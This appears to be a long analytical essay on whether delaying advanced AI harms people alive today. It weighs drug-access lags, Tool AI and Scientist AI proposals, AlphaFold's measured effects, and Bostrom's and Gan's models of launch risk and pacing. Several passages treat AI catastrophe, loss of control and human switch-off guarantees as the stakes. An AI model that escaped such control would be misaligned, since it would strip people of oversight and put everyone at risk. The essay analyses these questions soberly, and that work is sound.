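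Hepatitis C, which slowly damages the liver, became curable with a few months of pills when sofosbuvir arrived in 2013. The treatment initially cost $84,000 in the United States. Generic versions now cost less than $100 in some countries, but the World Health Organization estimates that only about a fifth of infected people had been treated by the end of 2022. Egypt did far better, testing nearly 50 million people in seven months in 2018 and 2019 and treating those infected for free. Egypt used the same drugs as other countries, so its success came from a low price and the government's active search for patients.

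GLP-1 drugs are at an earlier stage. Semaglutide's main patents in India and China expired in March 2026, opening those markets to cheap copies more than eight years after the drug was first approved in the United States. Melissa Barber and colleagues estimated that it could be made for less than $5 a month. A low price won't be enough in places without diabetes testing or refrigeration.

The farmer with back pain might therefore wait a long time. If advanced AI arrived in 2030 and found a good drug in a year, and trials then took ten years, the drug would go on sale in 2041, when she is 45. If it then reached her with the same lag as HIV drugs, she would get it in 2061, at 65. If Amodei is right that a very effective drug could get through trials in a year, and her government acted as Egypt's did, she could have it in the mid-2030s.

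Like any slow rollout, the lag moves her loss from a delay in AI to a later time, when fewer of today's people will still be alive, but it doesn't by itself make that loss smaller.

### Treatments that most people don't get

Many people have conditions that medicine can already treat fairly cheaply. The figures for sight and hearing come from the WHO. Those for diabetes come from the NCD Risk Factor Collaboration, a network of health researchers, and those for depression come from a 2022 review by Modhurima Moitra and colleagues.

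| Condition | Treatment | Share of people who get it |
|---|---|---|
| Poor sight from cataracts | A short operation | 17% |
| Poor distance vision that glasses can correct | Glasses | 36% |
| Hearing loss | Hearing aids | 17% |
| Diabetes, in adults over 30 | Pills or insulin | 41% |
| Major depression | At least a basic course of therapy or drugs | 23% in rich countries, 3% in poorer ones |

Non-specialists can sometimes treat depression. In Zimbabwe, Dixon Chibanda and colleagues trained older women without medical degrees to help people work through their problems on benches outside clinics. In a trial with 573 patients, 14% of those who got this help still had symptoms of depression after six months, compared with 50% of those who got usual care plus some information. Most new antidepressants produce a much smaller difference.

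Morphine relieves severe pain, has been available for about 200 years and costs very little, but hardly any of it reaches the poorest countries, partly because of strict drug laws and fear of addiction. In 2017 a commission set up by the medical journal *The Lancet* estimated that meeting the world's unmet need for morphine in palliative care would cost about $145 million a year at the lowest prices rich countries pay. Chronic back pain has no such remedy, though a review of 249 trials found that exercise reduces it by about 15 points on a 100-point scale.

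If advanced AI made poor countries richer, or did the work of the doctors and therapists they lack, it could help many patients years before it produced a new drug. Sceptics can reasonably say that people who lack glasses and morphine don't need a more intelligent machine, though advocates of faster AI development can reply that governments have failed to provide these things for decades.

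## How much of the gain could slower or narrower AI deliver?

If advanced AI comes ten years late, people still have existing models and narrow AI in the meantime. They lose only what advanced AI would have added beyond that, and the loss shrinks as existing and narrow AI do more.

As a made-up example, suppose advanced AI would improve life in a district by 100 points a year on some scale of wellbeing. Existing models could supply 40 of those points if every clinic and school used them well, but few do, so people get only 10. If advanced AI comes a year later, people lose 90 points if nothing else changes, or 60 if existing models come into full use. Advocates of caution can count the 40 points only if someone is actually going to deliver them, and advocates of speed can't assume the full 100 either, because clinics that ignore today's models might ignore better ones.

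The loss also depends on whether developers slow down or stop. Suppose AI needs four more improvements to become advanced AI, each worth a quarter of the total gain, and they would normally arrive after one, two, three and four years. If developers stop for four years and then resume at their old pace, every improvement comes four years late, and people lose four years of the full gain. If developers work at half speed instead, the improvements come after two, four, six and eight years. Advanced AI is just as late, but people lose only 2.5 years of the full gain because the first three improvements reach them sooner.

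If the earlier improvements in AI are worth little by themselves, people would lose about as much from slowing AI down as from stopping it. This would happen if the tasks AI still can't do hold back the gains until it can do nearly everything.

### Using the AI that already exists

Much of what AI has done for public services in developing countries so far comes from algorithms that make predictions, according to the World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026). Weather forecasts for farmers are an example. Nobody needs a larger chatbot to send more of them. General models have also spread quickly. Steam engines took about 80 years to reach lower-income countries, electricity took 40 and the internet took 20, but middle-income countries accounted for half of ChatGPT's traffic within six months of its launch. (The poorest countries still use it very little.)

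Basic medical care may not need much more intelligence than models already have. In a comment on *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI* (Barnett, 2026), Charlie Guthmann guessed in January that Google's next major model would be more than clever enough for primary care in developing countries. He also pointed out that many people smoke even though they know they shouldn't. The Nairobi trial partly supports him, since clinical officers often didn't follow advice that was already good.

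There should be plenty of computing power to run existing models. Epoch AI estimates that the memory chips shipped through 2027 could run 33 million to 171 million frontier-model agents at once, or billions if people used efficient open models. A delay that restricted chips as well as new models would lose some of this capacity.

### Tools instead of replacement workers

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who runs the AI-risk nonprofit Future of Life Institute, wants companies to build powerful new AI but keep it under human control. His essay *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2023, last revised 2025) argues that the danger comes from combining high capability, generality and autonomy in one system. A bot that bids in auctions is autonomous but neither general nor especially capable. AlphaGo, which beat the world's best Go players, is extremely capable at one game. Aguirre would allow systems that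 combine two of the properties, with a lot of care, but none that fully combine all three.

Aguirre calls what remains "Tool AI". This category is broader than narrow AI because it includes general systems that answer questions but don't act on their own. A tool that does act would need a guarantee, meaning an estimate of how likely it is to do something forbidden and a reason to believe that estimate. Aguirre hopes engineers will eventually be able to prove mathematically that, for example, a person can always switch a system off.

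In the chapter *Engineering the future*, Aguirre argues that people "may lose surprisingly little" by stopping at AI tools. Medicine already has millions of researchers, and tools could make them much more productive. He admits that cures would take longer, which he calls "a real cost". But he thinks humanity can wait to pursue any benefits that need more than tools until it is safe to do so, and that almost everyone will still get the rewards.

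That last claim is hard to accept if only people alive today count. About 60 million people die each year, so more than a billion would die before a 20-year wait ended, and many others would spend those years in pain. The claim is much more reasonable for a wait of two or three years.

AI tools have dangers too. Aguirre compares them to a chainsaw, which can hurt you but is still safer to own than a pet tiger. They could help someone make chemical weapons, impersonate people or displace workers, and he says only that "maybe" society can manage these risks. In 2026 he has also been arguing for legal liability and limits on access, as the Future of Life Institute's *Why We Should Build AI Tools, Not AI Replacements* describes. Building tools instead of replacements also has supporters outside the institute. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which came out of a January meeting in New Orleans,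 rejects what it calls a "race to replace" people in most jobs.

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues propose a "Scientist AI" that would have broad intelligence but no goals of its own and little ability to act. Researchers could use it to speed up science, and developers could use it as a guardrail around more independent systems.

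A system like this might lose to competitors that can run their own searches and experiments. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) proposes splitting the system in two to address this. One part only makes predictions. Separate software can search databases or run simulations, but only to make the current answer more accurate, and under rules that people can audit. This could work well for a biologist with a question, but it is less clear that it could replace a worker who has to run a project for months. The paper leaves the design of full agents for later. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) says that AI might exceed human performance without being an agent, but predicts that the systems with the most impact will be fully autonomous.

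### Barnett's reply

Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of Mechanize, a startup that aims to automate work across the economy, thinks AI tools would be a poor substitute for advanced AI. In the comments on his essay, Guy Raveh suggested speeding up development of specialised systems like AlphaFold and slowing down large language models, because the specialised systems have produced most of the scientific advances while language models have caused most of the worries.

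Barnett replied that AlphaFold will do much less for human health than general digital agents that can replace workers in many jobs. Medicine needs whole industries to develop, manufacture and deliver treatments. More medical research in 1925 wouldn't have given hospitals MRI scanners, because the scanners depended on other industries, including large plants for liquefying helium. For the same reason, he doubts that better medical AI could cure cancer or prevent Alzheimer's disease without broader economic progress.

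He also writes of general agents that "their utility is precisely what makes them risky." An agent that can carry out long projects in unfamiliar situations could speed up progress enormously, and people fear it for the same ability.

He and Ege Erdil made the economic argument at length in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*. US output per hour grew by about 1.9% a year from 1988 to 2022. They attribute about 0.4 points of that, or roughly a fifth, to research, half private and half public. Around half of the growth came from giving workers more equipment and buildings. The United States spends about 20 times as much on all labor as on research labor. An AI that helped only researchers would therefore not help with most of the work that makes people richer.

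The figure of a fifth probably understates research's contribution. When a firm buys a better machine, the statistics attribute much of the gain to investment, although someone had to invent the machine. They also leave out most of a cure's value to the person who gets it. Erdil and Barnett consider a much more generous estimate, which assigns to research all the growth that extra labor and equipment can't explain. Even then, they find that adding 1% to labor raises output about twice as much as adding 1% to research spending.

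COVID vaccines are a good example of Barnett's point about industries. They were developed quickly, but fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose by the end of 2021. The world was short of manufacturing capacity, and some poor countries were short of freezers and staff. General agents might have helped with all of these shortages. But rich countries had also bought up most of the early supply, and more capable AI wouldn't necessarily have changed that.

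Barnett's claim about danger seems too strong. Making an agent safer may always make it somewhat less useful, but that doesn't mean it loses most of its usefulness. Google DeepMind and its partner left viral proteins out of AlphaFold's public database for safety reasons, and biologists still got hundreds of thousands of other structures. An AI that reads X-rays in Malawi doesn't need the ability to run a company. Barnett's argument is stronger for the very largest gains, because replacing workers throughout an economy does seem to require AI that is general, capable and autonomous.

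### What AlphaFold has changed since 2021

AlphaFold 2 is probably the best test of what one excellent narrow system can do. It predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence of building blocks. Scientists use the shape to work out what the protein does and where a drug might attach. Finding a shape by experiment can take months or years and cost around $100,000.

Hill and Stein (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, measured what happened after AlphaFold's predicted shapes for hundreds of thousands of proteins became available in July 2021. They looked at a database of about 570,000 well-studied or important proteins. Scientists already knew the shapes of about 8% of them from experiments, so AlphaFold added little there, but it provided a great deal of new information about the rest. If a lack of shapes had been holding research back, work on the rest should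 have grown faster than work on the 8%.

Basic research increased on proteins without a previously known shape. Papers about them rose by 16–25% relative to papers about other proteins, and by 35–40% by 2024. Biologists still did experiments to find protein shapes, using AlphaFold's predictions as starting points. By the end of the period, more than half of the X-ray structures with no similar known shape to copy from relied on such a prediction, according to NBER's *AI Tools and Scientific Innovation* (2026).

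Hill and Stein found no detectable shift in early drug research towards the newly mapped proteins in three years. They counted published tests of whether possible drugs stick to each protein, an early step in finding a medicine. The estimate is imprecise, and companies keep many of these tests secret. The comparison would also miss any help that AlphaFold gave equally to drug research on newly mapped proteins and on the others.

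Hill and Stein think the more likely explanation is that researchers now know what the newly mapped proteins look like but not whether they matter in disease. Finding out takes experiments in cells and animals. Papers linking these proteins to disease have increased sharply, so drug research may follow. Hill and Stein doubt that scientists had already mapped every protein worth targeting, because as many as 4,500 proteins might be suitable targets and approved drugs act on only about 15% of them.

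Other evidence is a little more encouraging. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson (2025), in *AI in Science*, found that papers building on AlphaFold 2 were twice as likely as ordinary structural biology papers to be cited in clinical articles, and were also more likely to be cited in patents. But other leading methods in the field had a similar effect on patent citations, and individual researchers who used AlphaFold saw no increase in clinical citations. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson describe AlphaFold's effect on applied innovation as "moderate and mixed" in Innovation Growth Lab's *AI and science are colliding*.

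Google DeepMind's own account, *AlphaFold* (Hassabis, Jumper and colleagues, 2025), reports more than three million users, over a million of them in low- and middle-income countries. It also reports that AlphaFold helped reveal the shape of the main protein in "bad" cholesterol, which could help researchers design new heart drugs, though none of those are available to patients yet.

Isomorphic Labs (2026), the drug company that grew out of AlphaFold, raised $5 billion in November. Five years after its founding, it was still moving its first drugs towards human trials. An ordinary project takes about five and a half years to get that far, so the company's pace doesn't suggest that it has failed or that it is much faster than usual. As of October, no drug that AI discovered or designed had full US approval, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*.

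AlphaFold almost eliminated one slow step, but researchers then had to wait for the next one. This supports Barnett's view that one specialised tool can't transform medicine. It is much weaker evidence that general digital agents would have done so by now, because the missing work is largely physical. Of 14 tasks that medical scientists do, the Epoch AI essay classes only six as pure reasoning, and only one of those is among the five most important. The essay predicts that AI will take over a large share of ordinary jobs before it greatly speeds up medicine. If that's right, the first years of advanced AI could bring a lot of unemployment and few cures.

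### When a delay makes people wait longer

Many benefits also depend on infrastructure such as electricity, clinics and internet access. If it will be ready only years after advanced AI, a short delay in AI may not make anyone wait longer for those benefits.

Suppose advanced AI would arrive in year *T* and the foundations in year *F*. People benefit once both exist, so the benefits start in whichever year is later. If AI comes *d* years late, the extra wait is

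max(0, *T* + *d* − max(*T*, *F*)).

If AI arrives in year 3 and the foundations, such as power and clinics, are ready in year 8, the benefits start in year 8. Delaying AI by one year, to year 4, would lose people nothing, because the foundations would still be four years away. A ten-year delay would move AI to year 13, so the benefits would start five years later. The table shows how the result changes with the state of the foundations when *T* is 3.

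| Foundations ready | Extra wait from a 1-year delay | From a 5-year delay | From a 10-year delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Already | 1 year | 5 years | 10 years |
| Year 8 | 0 | 0 | 5 years |
| Year 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A patient near a well-equipped hospital in Boston is in the first row, while a family in a village that won't have electricity for 20 years may be in the last. For many benefits, then, people in rich countries could lose more from a short delay than people in poor ones, even though the poor have more to gain in the end.

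The right year for *F* depends on the benefit. Farming advice by voice call needs only a basic phone, which many poor farmers already have, while a machine that scans for cancer needs steady power, a technician and somewhere to refer patients for treatment. An average year can also be misleading. If half a country's people have the foundations by year 3 and the other half get them in year 13, the average is year 8, but with a one-year delay the first half still loses a full year of the benefit.

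If advanced AI came later, trials of the drugs it invents would start later too, because a trial can't begin until the drug exists. People could still build power lines while they waited for the AI.

### Subtracting what other AI can supply

The extra wait then has to be multiplied by the share of the gain that existing or narrow AI can't supply. In the earlier example, a ten-year delay cost the farmer 1.5 QALYs, or 0.15 for each year of waiting. If her district has to wait until year 8 for power and a clinic, the delay adds five years and costs her 0.75. If existing and narrow AI could supply 40% of the gain during those five years, her loss falls to 0.45. (These figures leave out discounting and the chance that the benefits never reach her.)

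The 40% is invented, and nobody has a good estimate of the real share. It is probably high for weather forecasts and basic medical advice, where the main problem is getting people to use what exists. It should be much lower for a new treatment for back pain, because researchers using today's tools haven't yet solved the biology. It is close to zero for the growth that would come from automating most jobs, because AI that could do that would count as advanced.

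Other AI could also supply more of the gain under a slowdown than under a ban, because general models would keep improving.

### Could AI build the foundations itself?

The strongest objection to this calculation follows from Barnett's reply. If general agents can do the work of engineers, planners and managers, they could help build the missing power lines and clinics. Year 8 would then come sooner with advanced AI, and delaying AI would delay those foundations too.

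Suppose advanced AI still arrives in year 3, when five years of work on the foundations remain, and doubles the speed of that work. The foundations are then ready 2.5 years later, in the middle of year 5. If AI comes one year later, in year 4, four years of work remain, and doubling the speed finishes them in year 6. People wait half a year longer, whereas the simple formula gave no extra wait. If AI comes ten years later, the foundations are ready in year 8 without it, and people wait until year 13 for the AI.

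| Effect of AI on the speed of building | Benefits start without a delay | Extra wait from a 1-year delay | From a 10-year delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Year 8 | 0 | 5 years |
| Twice as fast | Year 5.5 | 0.5 years | 7.5 years |
| Five times as fast | Year 4 | 0.8 years | 9 years |
| Instant | Year 3 | 1 year | 10 years |

If AI made building five times as fast, the farmer's loss from a ten-year delay would rise from 0.45 QALYs to 0.81. The objection matters even more for short delays, where the loss rises from zero to most of a year.

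The speedup in construction would depend heavily on robots. Software could plan a power grid, find faults and train electricians, but crews would still have to put up the poles, and someone would have to pay for them. Existing models can help with some of the planning, so not all of the improvement depends on advanced AI.

AI could also slow the work on these foundations if data centers in rich countries attracted the money and equipment that poor countries need for their grids. Suppose AI halved the speed of building in a poor country from the year it arrived. The benefits would start in year 13 without a delay and in year 12 with a one-year delay, so people in that country would be better off if advanced AI came a year later.

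## How much risk would better lives alone justify?

People would lose years of better life if advanced AI were delayed, but the delay could still be good for them if developers used the time to make AI less likely to kill everyone. Bostrom's timing model compares this loss with the reduction in risk for people alive today. Most of the benefit of AI in the model comes from living far longer, because he assumes that superintelligence could stop ageing. If AI improved lives without extending them, people should accept much less risk and often wait longer.

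### Launch now or never

Bostrom begins with a choice between launching superintelligence today and never launching it. People have about 40 years left on average, so he sets their chance of dying at 1 in 40 per year. After a successful launch, everyone stays as healthy as a 20-year-old in a rich country, and the chance falls to about 1 in 1,400. A failed launch kills everyone immediately. Launching gives people more quality-adjusted years on average if the risk of failure is below

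1 − (*q*₀ × *m*₁) / (*q*₁ × *m*₀),

where *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch, and *q*₀ and *q*₁ are the quality weights of life before and after it.

If people live 35 times as long but no better, the highest justifiable risk is 97%. Doubling the quality of life as well raises it only to 98.6%, because the extra years alone already bring the limit close to 100%.

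If AI doesn't change how long people live, *m*₁ equals *m*₀ and the rule simplifies to 1 − *q*₀/*q*₁. This is the risk that better lives alone would justify. The first column of figures below and the "20% better" row are new calculations with Bostrom's formula, and the rest are his results.

| Life after AI | Highest risk worth taking if lives get no longer | If people gain 20 years | If people live 1,400 more years |
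|---|---|---|---|
| No better | 0% | 33% | 97.1% |
| 20% better | 17% | 44% | 97.6% |
| Twice as good | 50% | 67% | 98.6% |
| Ten times as good | 90% | 93% | 99.7% |

Quality of life determines the results in the first column but barely affects those in the last. It is also the harder number to estimate. On the ordinary health scale, where full health is 1, a person's quality of life can double only if it starts at 0.5 or below. For a healthy person, "twice as good" has to mean something other than health, and nobody knows how to measure that.

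Even a 50% risk is more than most people would accept. Bostrom points out that few of us would toss a coin between doubling our remaining lifespan and dying now, and some of his later models allow for this reluctance. When a critic complained about the 97% figure, he replied that it only marks the point where launching stops raising life expectancy, and that he wasn't claiming that such a risk is acceptable.

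### Choosing a date

Nobody has to choose between now and never. People can wait while AI gets safer, and Bostrom assumes that safety research removes a fixed share of the remaining risk every year. The best moment to launch is when the risk has fallen to

*p*\* = *B*(*C* − *A*) / (*C*(*B* + *r*)).

The symbols mean:

- *A* = *q*₀ / (*m*₀ + ρ), the value of the rest of people's lives if AI never arrives. Here ρ is the discount rate.
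- *B* = *m*₀ + ρ, the rate at which the benefit shrinks while people wait, because some of them die and because later years count for less.
- *C* = *q*₁ / (*m*₁ + ρ), the value of life after a successful launch.
- *r*, the rate at which the risk falls. If safety research removes a share *g* of it each year, *r* = −ln(1 − *g*).

If the risk today is *p*₀ and that is above *p*\*, people should wait ln(*p*₀/*p*\*) / *r* years. Otherwise they should launch at once.

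In this formula, (*C* − *A*)/*C* is the now-or-never limit with discounting added. Multiplying it by *B*/(*B* + *r*) lowers the limit, because people who can wait for a safer launch should accept less risk. The faster safety improves, the less risk they should accept, though risk also falls to the lower limit sooner.

Suppose the risk starts at 50% and falls by a tenth each year. With the long lifespans and a 3% discount rate, the best wait is 11.3 years if life gets no better, 6.7 years if it becomes twice as good and 4.1 years if it becomes ten times as good. The best wait never drops below about 3.6 years, however good life becomes. Bostrom calls this saturation. Once life after the launch is good enough, further improvement barely shortens the best wait, because people must survive to enjoy it, and launching too early threatens their survival as much as waiting too long.

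Discounting can push either way. The table shows the best wait in years for the same 50% risk.

| Discount rate | Life no better | Life twice as good |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5% | 10.4 | 7.7 |
| 3% | 11.3 | 6.7 |
| 5% | 12.5 | 5.7 |

An impatient person cares less about extra centuries in the distant future, and so has less reason to take risks for them. But they are also keener to start a better life soon. In the second column, this keenness has the larger effect.

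### The same choice without longer lives

Suppose the risk starts at 20% and again falls by a tenth each year, with 3% discounting. In Bostrom's version, with long lifespans and doubled quality of life, the threshold is about 25%, so people should launch at once. Without the longer lifespans (again a new calculation from his formula), the threshold falls to 17% and people should wait about a year and a half. If AI makes life only 20% better, the threshold is 6% and the wait is about 12 years. Life would have to become roughly 2.4 times as good to justify launching immediately.

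These waits depend heavily on how much people discount the future. If AI doubles quality of life, the wait is seven years without discounting and zero at a 5% discount rate. When AI doesn't lengthen lives, a higher discount rate always favors an earlier launch.

The exact date also matters less than you might expect. In the next table, which assumes doubled quality of life and a 3% discount rate, 100 is the value of the best date for people alive today.

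| Launch after | Risk at launch | Value to people now living |
|---|---|---|
| 0 years | 20% | 99.6 |
| 1.5 years | 17% | 100 |
| 5 years | 12% | 98 |
| 10 years | 7% | 93 |
| 20 years | 2% | 82 |

If they waited ten years instead of a year and a half, people alive today would lose about 7% of the value of their future, and the risk of extinction would fall by ten percentage points. Someone who cares even a little about future generations should probably accept the longer wait, if safety research really can keep removing a tenth of the risk every year for a decade.

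A commenter on LessWrong, a forum where Bostrom posted the paper, found something similar in Bostrom's version with long lifespans and no discounting. With the same 20% risk, the best wait for a purely self-interested person is eight months. If people would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for the sake of future generations, the best wait is 11 years, and they could still expect about 1,000 years of life. The commenter also found that one of the tables lists the best wait for a 95% risk that falls by 1% a year as 14.3 years, when it should be 31.4. The formula gives 31.4, so the error seems to be only in the table.

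Another objection in the thread was that the wait might never end. If a three-year wait is best under the model today, another three years might look best when that time is up. That wouldn't happen if the risk had fallen as expected, because a lower risk means a shorter wait. But if safety research didn't reduce the risk, people could keep postponing.

Steady progress is a simplification. Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest just after the finished system exists. In one scenario, AI is ready in five years, and safety work reduces the risk by 5% a year until then. The risk then falls at a yearly rate of 70% for about four months, 25% for the following year, and 5% after that. With a starting risk of 20%, he finds that the best pause before deployment is about nine months. If AI doesn't lengthen lives, and without his allowance for risk aversion, the best pause is about 1.3 years,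 whether life becomes 20% better or twice as good. In both cases, people should deploy when the fast progress ends. So how good life will become affects the best length of a short, late pause much less than it affects the best date under steady progress.

### How much safer does a delay have to make AI?

A rougher calculation doesn't require a guess about how fast safety research will go. It assumes that a person has exactly 40 years left and that their life becomes twice as good when AI arrives, and it ignores discounting. Launching now with a risk *p* is worth 80 × (1 − *p*) years at today's quality. Waiting a year is worth one ordinary year plus 78 times the chance of a successful launch. If the initial risk is small, waiting is better when it cuts the risk by at least about 1.3 percentage points.

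The same sum gives about 17 points for a ten-year delay, but a small risk doesn't have 17 points to lose. Even a delay that removed all the danger would be worth ten years only if the risk started above 12.5%. With larger starting risks, smaller cuts are enough:

| Starting risk | Cut needed for a 1-year delay | Cut needed for a 10-year delay |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.2 points | Not possible |
| 20% | 0.8 points | 10 points |
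| 40% | 0.3 points | 3.3 points |
| Above 50% | None | None |

Above 50%, launching isn't worth it at all, so every year of waiting is a gain.

Matthew Barnett, who favors faster AI, has said he would accept a one-year delay that cut the risk of extinction by ten percentage points, but not a ten-year delay that cut it by one. He would refuse the longer delay because nearly a billion people who might otherwise have been saved would die during the decade. The table supports both choices even without counting those deaths, unless the starting risk is close to 50%.

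Most real proposals fall between his two examples. Amodei hopes for a delay of a year or two. If the risk is 10%, a two-year delay would be worthwhile as long as it brought the risk below about 8%. Barnett thinks the danger is already very low and that pausing wouldn't reduce it much, because planes, elevators and anesthesia became safer mostly through use, as people found and fixed problems. These examples are good evidence that use makes ordinary technologies safer, but they are weaker evidence about a failure that nobody survives, since no one would be left to fix it.

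### How much risk would money alone justify?

"Twice as good" is vague, but economists can be more specific if the benefit is higher consumption. In *The AI Dilemma* (2024), Charles Jones asks when society should continue AI's rapid progress and when it should stop. In one of his models, AI speeds up growth but carries the same chance of extinction every year, and society chooses how long to run it. According to Bostrom's summary of the results, the answer depends heavily on how quickly the value of extra consumption falls as people get richer, and people should accept much more risk if AI also lowers death rates.

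A simple example shows why the shape of the curve matters so much. Suppose AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year and has a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. Another year of AI is worth the risk as long as 10% more consumption is worth more than a 1% chance of losing everything, which is true until a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption. Someone who lives on $100 a day values a year of life at six times what they consume in it, so the risk is worth taking for them.

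With logarithmic utility, it takes 40 years to reach that point. By then, people are 55 times as rich and have run a 33% risk of extinction. If the value of extra money falls faster, so that wellbeing equals a constant minus 1/income, they should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57% richer and have run a risk of about 4%.

The second curve has a ceiling, so even infinite income would make life only 17% better for the person on $100 a day. That would justify a risk of at most 14% in a now-or-never choice, while another 20 years of ordinary life would justify 33%. Extra years don't lose value as they add up the way extra income does, so a comfortable person should accept more risk for a longer life than for a richer one.

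Tom Houlden extended this model in *'The AI Dilemma'* (2024) to include pauses that make AI safer. In August 2025 he announced that his code had contained an error, and that the corrected code produced cases where some pause was best. This is a reason to be careful with all these models, including the sums above, because small changes can switch the result from launching now to waiting.

### Do the poor and the sick have less to lose?

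The person on $100 a day is rich by world standards. Bostrom's argument for an earlier launch is strongest for people who are poor, old or sick. He considers the objection that poor countries have young populations, so poor people might have more years left and should be more patient. Life expectancy at birth can differ by more than 25 years between the richest and poorest countries. The gap in remaining years is much narrower, but poor people can still expect to die somewhat sooner.

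That is an average, though, and more than half of the people in extreme poverty are children. By the rough sum above, a one-year delay is worthwhile for a child with 70 years left if it cuts a small risk by at least 0.7 percentage points. For someone with ten years left, the cut has to be at least 5.6 points. A ten-year-old in a poor village therefore has more reason to wait than a pensioner in Boston, if AI would improve both lives by the same proportion.

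The farmer with back pain is a better test of what poverty itself changes. The table compares her with an invented office worker in a rich country. It uses her quality weights from the earlier example, the same 20% risk and 3% discounting, and no extra years of life.

| | Quality without AI | Expected quality with AI | Highest now-or-never risk | Best wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farmer, compared with her life today | 0.6 | 0.9 | 33% | 5 years |
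| Farmer, if ordinary progress helps her too | 0.75 | 0.9 | 17% | 12 years |
| Farmer, if AI also has only a 50% chance of reaching her | 0.75 | 0.825 | 9% | 18 years |
| Office worker, sure to benefit | 0.9 | 1.2 | 25% | 8 years |

In the first row, Bostrom is right that she should accept more risk than the office worker. By the third, she should accept much less, even though her life is still worse, because a failed launch would certainly kill her and a successful one might not help her.

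This also weakens the prioritarian argument for hurrying, because prioritarians give extra weight to harms to the worse off as well as to benefits. If the gains mostly go to people who are already comfortable while everyone shares the risk of extinction, that weighting favors waiting.

It is also hard to say how much the farmer has to lose. On the logarithmic curve from the last example, a life on $3 a day is worth about 40% as much as one on $100, so she should accept a 58% chance of death to move from one to the other. On the curve with a ceiling, every life on less than about $14 a day is worse than death. Billions of people live on less than that, and most of them would surely disagree. These curves may be reasonable for comparing two incomes, but they are a bad guide to whether a poor person's life is worth living.

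We know a bit more about how sick people value their lives, partly from a study that Bostrom cites for another purpose. In 1998, Joel Tsevat and colleagues asked hospital patients aged 80 or older how much of a remaining year they would give up to spend the rest of it in excellent health. More than two-thirds would give up at most a month. If we read their answers as quality weights, these patients gave their current health a weight of at least 11/12, or about 0.92. Someone with that weight should accept no more than about an 8% risk of death in exchange for perfect health.

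Bostrom uses the study to argue that old people still want to live and so would value the extra centuries, contrary to the view that anyone who reaches about seventy has already had a full life. But the study also suggests that sick people think they have a lot to lose. The argument for hurrying is much stronger for someone in constant severe pain, whose quality weight may be close to zero. If the weight were exactly zero, the rule would accept any risk short of certain death.

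### Who decides for them?

Tsevat and colleagues also asked the patients' surrogate decision-makers, who systematically underestimated how reluctant the patients were to give up time. Anyone who argues that poor or sick people should want an early launch could easily make the same mistake.

The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects that Bostrom's paper doesn't mention consent. A heart patient can choose the risk of an operation for himself, but launching advanced AI would put everyone at risk. Häggström thinks a solid majority of people should have to agree, though not everyone on Earth, since that would amount to a ban. He expects that the average person would find it absurd to accept even a 1% chance of an AI apocalypse in 2030 in return for a thousand years of life. This is his guess, and neither he nor Bostrom offers survey evidence.

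Jan Kulveit made the related point in the LessWrong discussion that quality-adjusted years leave out things people want, such as happy lives for their children and for the world not to end. Bostrom agreed that people want these things, but said they also love their parents, who would gain from an early launch. He thinks these concerns roughly cancel out, other things equal. On consent, he replied that you can work out what a choice would do to people without deciding who should make it, and that the real decision probably won't come from an ideal process anyway.

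This seems a fair defense of doing the calculation, but a much less convincing one for acting on it, because a launch exposes everyone to the same risk, including people who would accept only a smaller one. If the farmer would accept a 9% risk and the office worker 25%, a launch at 20% imposes a bad gamble on the farmer for the office worker's benefit.

Several critics thought the paper was misleading about its own conclusions. It considers only existing people and says it doesn't support any particular policy, but it also calls risky surgery "the appropriate analogy" for developing superintelligence, without adding "if only existing people count". Häggström calls the restriction to existing people a "deniability clause". Oliver Habryka, another commenter, argued that by the same reasoning, earlier generations should have gambled humanity's survival on any slim chance of immortality. Bostrom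 answered that he doesn't hold the person-affecting view as a complete account of ethics, but examines it as one part of a more plausible mixture, as he did with the opposite view in earlier papers. He also conceded that people might well quote the paper carelessly.

Other commenters questioned what a successful launch would be like. One noted that the calculations assume everyone gets the longer life. If only the world's roughly 3,000 billionaires got their 1,400 years, average life expectancy would rise by less than five hours. A commenter called cousin_it worried that a few powerful people might control the AI and keep everyone else in servitude forever, which would be worse than unequal access.

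The quality weights can include the possibility of surviving into a very bad life. Suppose success makes life twice as good, but there is also a 10% chance of a life as bad as today's is good. The highest acceptable risk of extinction in a now-or-never choice then falls from 50% to 35%. People with little power today would probably be the most exposed to such a life, which is another reason to doubt that the poor should be in the greatest hurry for advanced AI.

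### What pacing might achieve

All these calculations need to know how much safer AI would become during a delay. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, starts from the fact that nobody knows. The paper models an AI company under two promises. Its monthly risk of catastrophe must stay below a ceiling, and no stage of development may come more than 12 months late, so that a rival can't overtake it. (Catastrophe here means losing control of AI irreversibly, which might not kill everyone.)

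In one policy, the company first puts all its computing power into safety research and then follows its original development path. Its computing power quadruples every year, so if the company starts a year late, it can keep to the original pace with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, and use the rest for more safety research.

At full speed, the risk of catastrophe is 75%, a figure Gan takes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The policy cuts the risk to 8%, even if safety research is only just productive enough for both promises to hold. The company's customers lose 13% of the value of its AI services over five years.

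Gan doesn't assess whether that trade is worth it. If a catastrophe killed everyone and AI didn't lengthen lives, life would have to become four times as good to justify launching AI at a 75% risk of catastrophe. At an 8% risk, it would have to become only 9% better. By that standard, a year's delay would be well worth it.

The 13% understates the problem for anyone who already depends on AI, though, because customers lose all of the services for the first two years, when the company has no computing power to spare for them. A clinic in Nairobi that checks its diagnoses with the company's model would have to do without it. If safety research is as productive as Gan's main scenario assumes, another version needs only seven and a half months of pure safety work, and customers lose 4.1% of the five-year value.

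If safety research is less than about 57% as productive as that, no policy would let regulators keep both promises. They would have to either accept more danger or make everyone wait longer and risk letting a rival take the lead.
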